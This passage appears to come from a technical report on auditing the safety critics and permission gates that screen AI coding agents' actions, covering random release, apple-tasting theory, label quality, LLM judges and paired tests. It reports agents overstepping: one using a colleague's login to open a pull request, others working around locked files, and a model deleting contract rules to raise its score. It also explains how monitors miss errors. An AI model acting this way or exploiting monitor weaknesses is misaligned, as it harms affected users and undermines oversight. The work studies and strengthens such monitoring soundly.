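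Very low release probabilities create very large weights. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe's estimates covered a rolling 90-day window, and they jumped whenever such a payment entered or left it.

The method also assumes that the cases are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat handles this by making one random choice for the whole payment session. An agent that retries after a block creates the same problem. If each attempt had a 5% chance of release, an agent that tried ten times would get through about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The software should therefore make one random choice for each task or comment thread.

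Whether random release is acceptable depends on what the gate blocks. In the worked audit, releasing 5% of the 4,000 blocked outputs would send out 200, about 140 of which were blocked correctly. If those are trivial remarks about code, developers lose a few minutes, but if they are shell commands, the company has deliberately allowed unacceptable actions, including some that can't be undone and some that harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

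Release therefore suits low-risk comments and messages, but never outputs that might expose secrets, destroy data or act on someone else's property. Something other than the critic's score, such as a fixed list of output types, should determine what counts as low-risk, because the experiment is testing the critic's judgement. The results don't cover outputs that are never released, because a release probability of zero has no inverse. To audit those outputs, an auditor must have people read them or run them in an isolated copy, as in Caper.

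Random release also measures only the outputs that the gate blocks. Stripe learns about most of the fraud it lets through because cardholders dispute the charges, usually within two months. But an agent that deletes the wrong file may never draw a complaint, so the auditor still has to sample the outputs that the gate lets through.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, turned one-sided feedback into a mathematical problem. A learner inspects apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether an apple was good. Tasting an apple corresponds to a gate passing an output, so a tasted rotten apple is a miss and a discarded good one is a false block.

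Their main result compares this learner with one that sees the answer every time. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, state it as follows. Suppose a method with full feedback tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. A randomised version of it, which learns only from what it tastes, can then handle T apples with an expected number of mistakes of at most

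M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

The randomised version sometimes tastes an apple that the original method would have discarded. A simplified version with a fixed probability q shows where the formula comes from. The extra tasting adds at most qT rotten apples. Each time the method is about to discard a good apple, it has a chance q of tasting it and learning from the mistake, so on average it takes about 1/q such apples to correct one error. With at most M₋ errors to correct, the total is at most

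M₊ + qT + M₋/q

This is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), which gives the formula.

For example, a critic might make at most 50 misses and 10 false blocks if it saw the result of every output. With one-sided feedback, the limit on its expected mistakes over 100,000 outputs rises from 60 to 2,050, even at the best testing rate, q = 1%. About half of the increase comes from testing outputs it would have blocked, and the rest comes from good outputs it blocks before it learns to release them. With four times as many outputs, the limit roughly doubles, so the limit on the mistake rate falls by about half.

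No method can avoid this growth in every case. Raman and colleagues give an example where exactly one kind of apple among infinitely many is good. With full feedback, the learner discards everything until its first mistake and then knows the answer. With apple tasting, it has to keep trying apples it expects to be rotten, and its mistakes grow with √T. If only one kind is rotten, the learner can taste everything and learn from its first bad apple. Similarly, a gate that blocks most of what it sees has to let through many bad comments to discover a rare kind of useful one.

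Randomness matters more when the labels are noisy, as developers' reactions are. Chase and Mehalel proved that a learner can work without random choices but may make more mistakes. If even the best available rule disagrees with about √T of the labels, a randomised learner's mistakes can grow roughly with √T, while one that makes no random choices can be forced into a number that grows with T^(3/4). For T = 100,000, these are about 316 and 5,600, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors.

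An auditor with a store of old drafts can choose which one to test next, an advantage that the original model leaves out. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study this version and compare it to a company choosing which applicants to interview. When some rule fits every label, the mistakes on some problems grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. With noisy labels, the worst case for any learnable problem still grows roughly with the square root of that number.

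### A critic retrained on its own passes

These results assume that the learner sometimes tests cases it expects to reject. A critic retrained only on the outputs it passed doesn't do this. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that such a learner may never correct its mistakes. In their example, a tenth of cases belong to a group that shares no features with the rest and is only just worth accepting. If an unlucky first sample makes that group look slightly worse than it is, the learner rejects every case in it. The learner then gets no more labels for the group, so its total loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of cases.

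Greptile's 2024 filter could get stuck in a similar way. It blocked a comment if similar comments had drawn at least three downvotes and fewer than three upvotes. Suppose 60% of a team's votes on some kind of comment would be upvotes. The filter blocks that kind if the third downvote arrives before the third upvote, which has the same probability as getting at least three downvotes in five votes:

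10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.32

So the filter has about a one-in-three chance of blocking a kind of comment that most of the team likes. Once it does, nobody sees new comments of that kind, so the missing upvotes can come only from votes on older ones. If the filter released one in twenty of these blocked comments, votes on them would eventually correct most such errors.

Jiang and colleagues propose a method that needs no random release. It accepts a case if

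estimated value + allowance for uncertainty > cutoff

The allowance is large for cases unlike any the model has labels for, and shrinks as labels arrive. A critic using this rule would let through comments of an unfamiliar kind until it had enough reactions to judge them. The method did better than the usual alternatives on several benchmark datasets. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* tests newer methods on cascades of language models, trading accuracy against compute, but does not test them on an output gate.

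But exploration doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues cite Sculley's study of email spam, in which a simple greedy strategy did better than the random tasting that Helmbold's group proposed. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023), a paper on bank loans, finds that giving every applicant the benefit of the doubt greatly increases the number of bad loans.

A permission gate that was more lenient with unfamiliar commands would be dangerous, because those are the most important ones to stop. An audit can supply the missing labels instead. In the worked example, reviewers judged 200 of the 4,000 blocks, so each judged block could go into the critic's next training set with a weight of 20, the same as one of Stripe's released payments. None of the blocked commands would have to run.

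## Who decides that the gate was wrong?

The worked audit assumed that its reviewers were always right. Its 12% miss rate came from two bad outputs among 500 that the gate had passed. Reviewers who mislabel one acceptable output in 200 as bad would report two or three bad outputs in that sample even if the gate had missed nothing. An auditor therefore has to know how reliable the reference labels are and what they measure.

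Different sources can label the same decision differently. Suppose the gate blocks the command to delete old branches from the shared server. A security expert who reads the request and the company's rules may conclude that the developer never authorised the deletion, so the block was right. A policy engine, which looks up who holds which permissions, may label the block wrong because the developer's account can delete branches. If the developer overrides the block without reading the command, a label based on users' behaviour also counts the block as wrong. A larger model can read everything the expert read, but it may misread the request in the same way the critic would.

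### Three experts and 200 cases

Jing and colleagues describe in unusual detail how their test set, AuthorizationPairs, was labelled. Three annotators with experience in security and access control judged whether the operation was lawful or forbidden in each of 200 contexts, four for each of the fifty scenarios. They worked independently, using a shared guideline that gave a lawful and a forbidden example for each of fourteen kinds of authorisation. They saw the same policy, request and evidence as the critics, but not the critics' answers.

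All three agreed on 186 of the 200. Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, measures agreement beyond chance, but it works for more than two annotators:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of annotator pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if everyone labelled at random with the same overall frequencies. All three pairs agree in the 186 unanimous contexts and one pair in three agrees in the 14 that split two to one, so P is (186 + 14/3)/200, or about 0.953. About half the contexts are lawful, so Pₑ is about 0.5 and κ is about 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

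The annotators then discussed the 14 split cases and changed the majority label in three of them. A gate that decided every case correctly would have appeared to make three errors in 200, or 1.5%, if scored against the original majority votes. Label errors at that rate hardly matter when the true miss rate is 17%, but they would far outnumber the gate's real errors at a false-block rate of 0.4%.

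The experts' job was in some ways easier than an auditor's. They saw each scenario's four contexts together, which made the differences easier to notice, and they had a written policy for every case. Two cases can still be read differently. In one, someone withdraws an audit approval while a separate marketing approval stays active, but the evidence doesn't identify the marketing approval's issuer again. The experts accepted that approval, but on a stricter reading the case is undecided. Jing and colleagues also warn that people who work in medicine, law or finance might interpret some of the policies differently.

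### Labels from policy engines and users

Another part of AuthorizationPairs needed no annotators. It contains 1,594 requests from public examples for two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cedar. One request is for Diana to view an expense report. Under the policy, whoever submitted a report can edit it, and anyone who can edit it can view it. Diana submitted the report, so the engine always returns "yes".

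Such a label is exact, but it shows only whether the formal policy permits a request given the stored data. If a company forgets to remove a former contractor's access, the engine will label the contractor's requests as permitted. An engine also can't determine what a vague request such as "clean up old branches" covers.

Users' behaviour can show things that experts and engines can't, such as whether a developer found a comment useful enough to act on. But it is a poor guide to safety. In Anthropic's study, testers approved 910 dangerous commands, and auto mode correctly blocked 800 of them. If the testers' decisions were the reference labels, those 800 blocks would count as errors, and auto mode would have a false-block rate of 88% on these commands.

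### Disagreement about quality

People agree less about whether a text is good than the three experts did about authorisation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used nine sets of texts that people had already scored, including essays and chatbot replies. For six sets with several raters, it compared each rater's score with the rounded average of the others' scores. The two matched exactly 51% of the time for learners' essays and 73% for one set of dialogue replies, with the other four sets in between. Exact agreement is harder on a scale with several levels than on a yes-or-no question, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the experts' 93%.

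For a quality gate, some of this disagreement reflects real differences between teams, so a label averaged over several teams will be wrong for some of them. Greptile's filter uses each team's own votes, and an auditor can ask members of each team to label the comments that team receives.

Other disagreements arise because one reviewer misses a defect. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two annotators independently read 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and 8 conversations were on both lists. They disagreed on another 8, and in 7 of those one annotator had overlooked a real defect. An audit with a single reviewer will therefore tend to understate the miss rate.

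The two annotators agreed on 90% of the conversations, but kappa was only 0.61. Most conversations had no defect, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance. If half the conversations had contained defects, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.80. Bad outputs are rare in most live traffic, so a low kappa there may partly reflect the base rate. Auditors should therefore report the raw agreement as well.

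### When the policy changes

Gomes and McPeak write that whenever Cursor changed the kinds of behaviour its critic should recognise, the company had to relabel or rebuild its test set of 6,122 labelled actions. Otherwise, the set would have tested the critic against an outdated understanding of the problem.

Suppose a company used to block all uploads to outside storage but now allows uploads to its backup provider, and 120 old rows containing uploads to that provider are still labeled "block". A gate that follows the new policy perfectly will appear to make 120 misses that a gate still following the old policy would avoid. If the company records the rule and policy version behind each label, it can find the affected rows without rereading all 6,122.

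Software that converts human judgements into labels can introduce errors. Wahi describes a program that turned contract reviewers' comments into labels. If a particular phrase was missing from a record, the program entered "no violation", even when the reviewer had described one. An agent then lost points for correctly reporting that tax clauses were missing. A second model, which rewrote the agent's instructions to improve its score, deleted the rules about tax. A critic retrained on wrong labels could learn to make the same kind of mistake.

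### A model as auditor

Few companies can pay people to label every output, so many use a model as the judge. Jing and colleagues tried this as a cross-check with Qwen3.5-9B, a small general-purpose model. It returned 196 usable labels and disagreed with the experts on 17. In 16 of those cases, it would have blocked an operation the experts considered lawful. If its labels had replaced the experts' labels, a perfect gate would have appeared to miss 16 of 115 forbidden operations, or 14%. Larger models do better on these cases, as shown by the two critics with perfect scores.

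Agreement is lower on questions of preference. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 picked the same winner as people in 68% of comparisons between two models' answers.

Testing a judge on the examples used to tune it can hide its errors. One of Wahi's judges, which scored the quality of code, reached 80% agreement on the 15 projects used for tuning but only 51.9% on all 54. Even the lower figure mostly measures agreement with another model, because engineers had scored only those 15 projects and a model tuned on their scores had labelled the other 39. The judge described one library's error handling as defensive and gave the library four out of five, although it contained production passwords and silently discarded errors.

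A judge damages an audit most when it makes the same mistakes as the gate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared general-purpose models from three companies with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which, like many critics, return probabilities and write no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the general-purpose models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

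Part of this overlap may come from the labels. If the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out, every model working from those criteria would differ from the raters in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports shared errors, which are more common among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Choosing a judge and critic from different companies should therefore help, but it would not make their errors independent.

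The effect on an audit can be severe. Suppose the gate blocks 90 of 100 dangerous outputs and misses the other 10. A judge recognises 90 of the same 100 as dangerous and flags no safe outputs.

| Judge's errors | Recognised among the 90 blocks | Recognised among the 10 misses | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the gate's | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Mostly the same as the gate's | 89 | 1 | 1.1% |

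The judge is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second it makes the gate look nine times better than it is. Adding judges and looking for disagreements may not reveal this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when several models consistently make the same error, they don't contradict each other. So people still have to label some of the passed outputs.

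A judge can also flag defects that are never counted as failures. In a batch of 100 conversations with the food-ordering agent, the automatic check reported no failures, but people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge had flagged many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, its notes described suspected bugs in 125. But the pass-or-fail result didn't depend on the judge's scores or notes. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Running a few known bad conversations through the whole system would have exposed this fault.

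### Correcting a judge's count

If an auditor knows how often a judge errs in each direction, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 for medical screening can correct its count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. Let π be the true share of bad outputs, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad outputs it flags) and c its specificity (the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged). The judge then flags a share

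p = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

and solving for π gives

π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity that flags 10% of a sample, the true rate is

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85 ≈ 5.9%

In a sample of 1,000, that means about 59 bad outputs. The judge flags 53 of them, along with 47 acceptable ones.

The result depends heavily on the specificity, which the auditor has to estimate from human-labelled cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction with GPT-5.4, which had correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative cases. The Wilson interval for its specificity is 91% to 99%, so the true rate in the example could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

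The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J and is 0.85 in the example. When J is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of five points in the estimate. If the judge flags nothing (p = 0), the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate, so the formula could not have recovered the food-ordering agent's 23 defects.

The formula also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the audited sample as in the cases used to measure them. In the example with shared errors, the judge recognised 90% of all dangerous outputs but only 10% of those the gate had missed, so correcting its count of misses with the 90% figure would hardly help. The auditor needs to measure sensitivity on outputs that the gate passed.

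The assumption can also fail for a new agent. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models could lead an evaluator to conclude confidently that the better model was worse.

### A few human labels and many model labels

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. In the form that Fiedler gives, the estimate is

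people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the human-labelled sample)

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 outputs and flags 10%. People label another 400, drawn at random from the same month, and find that 6% are bad. The judge flags 10.5% of those 400, so the small sample probably contains slightly more bad outputs than usual. With λ = 0.52, the estimate is 6% + 0.52 × (10% − 10.5%), or about 5.7%.

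λ controls how much weight the judge gets. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, because the judge's average error cancels out between the two samples. Errors shared with the gate therefore make the method less useful without biasing it.

How much labelling it saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. With plenty of model labels and the best λ, n human labels are worth

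n / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the true rate is 5.9%, ρ² is about 0.44, so 400 labels with the judge give about the same precision as 720 without it. The saving nearly disappears when bad outputs are rare. Only 0.4% of the passes in the worked audit were bad, so the judge's false alarms would far outnumber its correct flags. There, ρ² falls to about 0.06, and 500 labels with the judge are equivalent to only about 530 without it.

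The method assumes that the human-labelled outputs are representative of the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also require the auditor to choose cases without regard to earlier results. A team that labels 100 random outputs and then labels more of the kinds that looked worst needs one of the newer versions that allow this. Every version treats the human labels as correct, so reviewers' mistakes carry over into the estimate.

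### Can an action that nobody forbade be an error?

Reviewers can read the same transcript correctly and still disagree about the label. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a model continue real coding sessions as the user, while a judge decided whether the agent overstepped. In one scenario the user only asks questions, and any file edit counts as overstepping. A human reviewer who checked ten of these transcripts agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had changed only comments or documents while answering. The reviewer considered these edits immaterial, but the written rule covered every edit, so Lim and Neo kept the judge's labels.

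*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an action can be an error even if nobody forbade it. Users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it, and it can complete a task while doing damage the user never agreed to. One of Lim and Neo's agents couldn't upload code with the user's own login, so it switched to a colleague's and opened a pull request in her name. The simulated user objected that this would notify her team and credit her with the work. If only breaches of stated rules counted as errors, letting this through would not count against the gate.

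The opposing argument is that a miss rate should measure the critic's judgement, but most of the out-of-scope labels in Yang and colleagues' tests depended on rules the critic never received. Such a rate also changes with the wording of the request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing the statement of what was authorised raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

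The right count depends on its purpose. An estimate of harm should include the case where the agent used the colleague's login, because the colleague is affected whether or not anyone had prohibited using it. A company choosing between two critics learns more from cases where the critics had the relevant rule.

Another of Lim and Neo's scenarios shows why it helps to report both counts. Agents had to edit a file that was locked against changes, and in 87 to 94% of runs they tried to get around the lock. Some may have treated the lock as a fault to repair. After the researchers added a written rule against editing locked files, two of the three models stopped doing this entirely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 runs. Only those 13 runs clearly broke a stated rule. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a miss rate also describe how they labelled the actions,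 what limits the requests stated, and what information the critic had about each target.

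## How can you test a gate's reasons, and a change to it?

A critic can match every reference label in a test and still fail in use. If every deletion in the test set is unauthorised, a critic that blocks any command containing `delete` scores perfectly, but it will also block deletions its users ask for. A paired test catches this by keeping the output the same and changing only the fact that should decide the case. In one version, a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent drafts a command that deletes two branches from the shared server. In the other, the developer names both branches and asks the agent to delete them, and the agent drafts the same command. The critic should block the command in the first version and allow it in the second.

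A gate that always blocks, or always passes, gets one verdict in each pair right. If the tester gives credit only when both verdicts are right, that gate scores zero.

### Fifty operations in four contexts

Jing and colleagues built AuthorizationPairs, the test set described earlier, on this principle. Each scenario repeats the same request in four contexts, keeping details such as the amount and the recipient fixed and changing only the evidence about who has permission. In the two lawful contexts, permission often comes from different sources, such as an active delegation in one and an accepted handover in the other, so the test can reveal a critic that recognises only one of them.

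If the critic allows an operation, a program carries it out in a local test environment, and separate checks confirm the effect, for instance by reading the account balances. Ten scenarios served only to check that the software worked. The other forty gave these results (Qwen3Guard, the control described earlier, is left out):

| Critic | Forbidden operations run (of 80) | Permitted operations run (of 80) | Unusable decisions (of 160) |
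|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |

PolicyGuard let through almost equal numbers of forbidden and permitted operations, so a pass from it was almost no evidence that an operation was authorised. The two perfect scores mean that harder scenarios are needed to tell the best critics apart.

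The 1,594 requests labelled by policy engines are harder. Of the 1,215 that Jing and colleagues kept for testing, Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% correctly, Safeguard 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B 69.4%. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, letting Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Most of Safeguard's errors were wrong refusals. For example, it refused to let Diana view her own expense report because it missed that the policy gives her access indirectly.

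The test requests include 24 pairs with the same policy and question but different stored data. Qwen3.5-27B got both answers right in 23 pairs and Safeguard in 20. Qwen3.5-9B got both right in only 4, fewer than the 6 expected from tossing a coin. Its 69.4% score therefore greatly overstates how well it used the evidence.

These public examples may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results for all three. Every case is also a single decision, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a critic handles a long task.

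### Blocked does not mean denied

Jing and colleagues also asked the same models for verdicts in different formats. Direct review asks only for a decision. Structured review also asks for the policy's requirements, the critic's findings and the supporting evidence, all in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Schema review uses the same prompt as structured review, but the software restricts the model's output to text that fits the required format. This restriction adds no information about permissions.

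They ran each format three times on the 160 cases, with a different random seed each time and the models' reasoning mode switched off. Each cell shows one number per run.

| Model and format | Forbidden operations run (of 80) | Permitted operations run (of 80) | Unusable decisions (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, direct | 3, 0, 14 | 57, 41, 71 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, structured | 1, 1, 2 | 13, 10, 10 | 117, 121, 124 |
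| Qwen3.5-9B, schema | 6, 0, 3 | 69, 68, 68 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, direct | 1, 0, 2 | 74, 73, 74 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, structured | 1, 1, 0 | 48, 45, 51 | 48, 50, 48 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, schema | 0, 0, 0 | 75, 75, 74 | 0, 0, 0 |

Qwen3.5-9B with structured review gave no readable verdict in about three quarters of the cases, and the program blocked the operation each time. Counting only the forbidden operations it let through therefore makes it look like an excellent critic. The unreadable replies had not run out of space. In an earlier run with 125 unusable decisions, 124 had JSON syntax errors in the lists of evidence, and the other had a list that was too long.

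Enforcing the format made every decision readable and let most of the permitted operations run. It also showed that the model's judgements were worse than the blocks had suggested. In the first run, the number of forbidden operations that went through rose from one to six.

A refusal, like a syntax error, can make a gate look better than it is. This happened when Yang and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's critic.

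### Gained and lost requests

In a separate single run of Qwen3.5-9B, 60 of 80 permitted operations ran under direct review and 71 ran under schema review. We can't tell from these totals whether some operations ran under direct review but not under schema review. At least 60 + 71 − 80 = 51 operations must have run under both, so the switch to schema review could have lost up to nine of the original 60.

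Jing and colleagues gave every request a fixed identifier so that they could compare its results before and after the change. Thirteen requests succeeded only after the change, and two succeeded only before it. Those two were a $75 refund by an employee authorized to refund up to $100 and an update to a patient's care plan after a clinical handover. A company that mainly handles small refunds could find the new version worse, even though more requests succeeded overall.

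The three repeated runs of each model show how much a total can hide:

| Model and run | Succeeded both times | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, run 1 | 56 | 1 | 13 | +12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, run 2 | 41 | 0 | 27 | +27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, run 3 | 65 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, run 1 | 73 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, run 2 | 72 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, run 3 | 72 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

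In the last row, the total stayed at 74, but four requests had changed places.

Some of these changes are probably chance. If the format made no difference, each request that changed would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would then occur about 0.7% of the time. But two permitted requests come from each scenario, and a critic that misreads the policy may get both wrong. Treating each scenario as one unit to account for this raises the figure to 1.6%. In the repeated runs, only the gain of 27 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

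### Running the same case again

One run isn't enough to test a critic. In three direct-review runs with the same prompt and cases, Qwen3.5-9B let through 3, then 0, then 14 forbidden operations. A company that saw only the second run would have thought its critic caught every forbidden operation.

Cursor looks for this instability, which Gomes and McPeak call flapping, by running each test case several times. The number of repeats matters. If the critic allows a case with probability q, and the runs are independent, the probability that k runs all agree is

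qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ

If the critic allows a case 60% of the time, every run will give the same verdict in 28% of three-run tests but in only 0.6% of ten-run tests. If it allows the case 5% of the time, all ten runs will still give the same verdict about 60% of the time. Ten runs are therefore enough to find badly unstable cases, but a command that could wipe a database needs many more.

Repeated runs also provide a baseline for judging an update. If two runs of the old version disagree on 30 cases, 35 disagreements between the old version and the new one are weak evidence that the update changed anything. Yang and colleagues used fresh verdicts from the unchanged critic as the baseline for each of their changes.

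A stable critic can still be wrong, of course. With schema review, Qwen3.5-27B blocked five or six permitted operations in every run.

### Adding a second reviewer

A company worried about misses might add another critic and require both to approve. The pair can never approve more than either critic would alone, so misses can only fall and false blocks can only rise. Jing and colleagues measured the exchange on the 1,215 policy-engine requests:

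| Critics that must approve | Wrong approvals (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |
| All three | 0 | 502 |

Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B is an obvious improvement, since it removes 260 wrong approvals and loses only eight lawful ones. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B makes the gate look perfect if you count only wrong approvals, but it removes just one of those and loses 171 lawful approvals. Five of the 171 were lost to unusable decisions and 166 to real denials.

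Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the base rate, π. If r is the cost of a wrong approval relative to a false block, the second critic pays for itself when

r > [(1 − π)/π] × (171/767) / (1/448)

If 1% of requests are forbidden, r has to exceed about 9,900 for adding Safeguard to do more good than harm. In the earlier example of the shared branches, a miss was 1,200 times as bad as a false block, so adding Safeguard would do more harm than good. One error in 448 gives only a rough estimate of Qwen3.5-27B's miss rate, but the conclusion would hold even if the true rate were 1.2%, near the top of the 95% interval, and Safeguard caught every miss. In that case, r would still have to exceed roughly 1,800.

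The order of the critics changes the number of model calls but not which requests they approve. Putting Safeguard first takes 1,815 calls instead of 1,973, because it blocks more requests and passes fewer on.

### Replaying logged outputs

Jing and colleagues worked out these combinations from stored verdicts, without rerunning any model. A company that logs its critic's scores can test a new threshold the same way. To test a new model or prompt, it has to run the logged inputs through the new version and record the verdicts without acting on them. Yang and colleagues tested recorded actions this way, which was possible because a layer of software between each agent and its critic logged every action and decision.

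A replay should use the same software as the live gate. Cursor runs its tests through its production system, including the critic's file searches and the code that parses its verdicts, so a malformed reply shows up in the test.

Replays also make human review much cheaper. If both versions give the same verdict on an output, they are both right or both wrong, so that output can't affect the comparison. Reviewers need to label only the disagreements:

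change in misses = bad outputs newly passed − bad outputs newly blocked

change in false blocks = good outputs newly blocked − good outputs newly passed

Suppose a company replays 100,000 outputs through both versions of a gate and finds 600 that only the new version blocks and 500 that only the old one blocks. Reviewers find that 90 of the 600 are bad, as are 60 of the 500. The new version therefore makes 30 fewer misses and 70 more false blocks, so it is better if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false block. Reviewers only have to label the 1,100 outputs on which the versions disagree, and the company doesn't need to know how many bad outputs both versions miss.

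A replay can't show how the agent would have responded to the new version's decisions. If the new version blocks the third step of a task, the agent may never take the logged fourth step. Rerunning whole tasks does show how the agent responds, but the agents in Yang and colleagues' reruns proposed nothing out of scope, so the critics' miss rates could be measured only on the replayed actions.

According to a third-party blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, OpenAI gave Codex's reviewer a new prompt in version 0.144.0, released on 9 July 2026, and the reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads to private repositories as data theft. Version 0.144.2 restored the old prompt four days later. The post quotes a release note that mentions "rolling back a prompting regression", which supports the reversal, but the post is the only source for what the reviewer blocked. If that account is right,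 replaying a day of routine uploads would probably have exposed the fault.

### When the reason and the verdict disagree

Many critics explain their verdicts. Developers use the explanations to find faults in a policy, and agents use them to choose a safer next step. Both uses depend on the explanation being related to the verdict.

A classifier's reasoning sometimes contradicts its label. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe safety classifiers that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, and others whose reasoning supports a harmless reading but whose label is unsafe. They score each explanation on whether it applies the written policy correctly and whether the label follows from the explanation. Classifiers were less accurate on cases with lower scores. Training on explanations that passed both checks reduced the conflicts, and a further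 step that aligned the model's internal processing reduced them more. Harm detection improved slightly. On five sets of prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.6%, compared with 80.8% for GuardReasoner, an earlier classifier of about the same size.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that judge factual claims. The judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict, which could favour neither side. In most cases where they wrongly picked a side, they had already listed the opposing evidence. Two open-weight judges had listed it less often, in 27 of 58 such cases and 13 of 37.

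Conflicts like these are easy to find in a log because the reasoning and the verdict are recorded together. They can also help identify what to fix. Codex's explanations for approving poorly authorised actions usually mentioned the limited damage, which showed Yang and colleagues that the policy let low risk outweigh missing permission.

### Does the verdict depend on the reason?

An explanation can fit a verdict without having influenced it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this with legal decisions. They kept the facts of each case, replaced the governing statute or precedent with an unrelated one, and read the model's developing verdict from its internal activations. When asked, seven open-weight models correctly named the governing statute or precedent in 67 to 100% of their answers. But replacing it changed the verdict in at most 22% of cases on one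 benchmark, and in 30 to 77% on the other three.

A verdict can stay the same when the cited law is swapped for another, because the facts point the same way whatever the law says. Even then, the citation is poor evidence that the model applied the law it named. The same test would work on a permission gate: if the critic blocks an upload and cites the rule on customer data, the tester replaces that rule with one about office hours and runs the case again. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, developers of guard models that reason before deciding generally publish no analysis of whether the reasoning reflects the decision.

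### A true reason that doesn't help

An explanation can be true and still leave the agent stuck. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has too much in savings and already owns a home, either of which disqualifies it. A model correctly explains that the savings are over the limit. The family brings them under the limit, applies again and is refused because it owns a home.

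The study defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that is enough for a denial by itself. Let Δ be the facts that an explanation cites and the applicant could change. Then changing them can reverse the decision exactly when

Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

The family's reasons are {savings} and {home}. An explanation that cites only the savings misses the second, while one that cites both covers everything.

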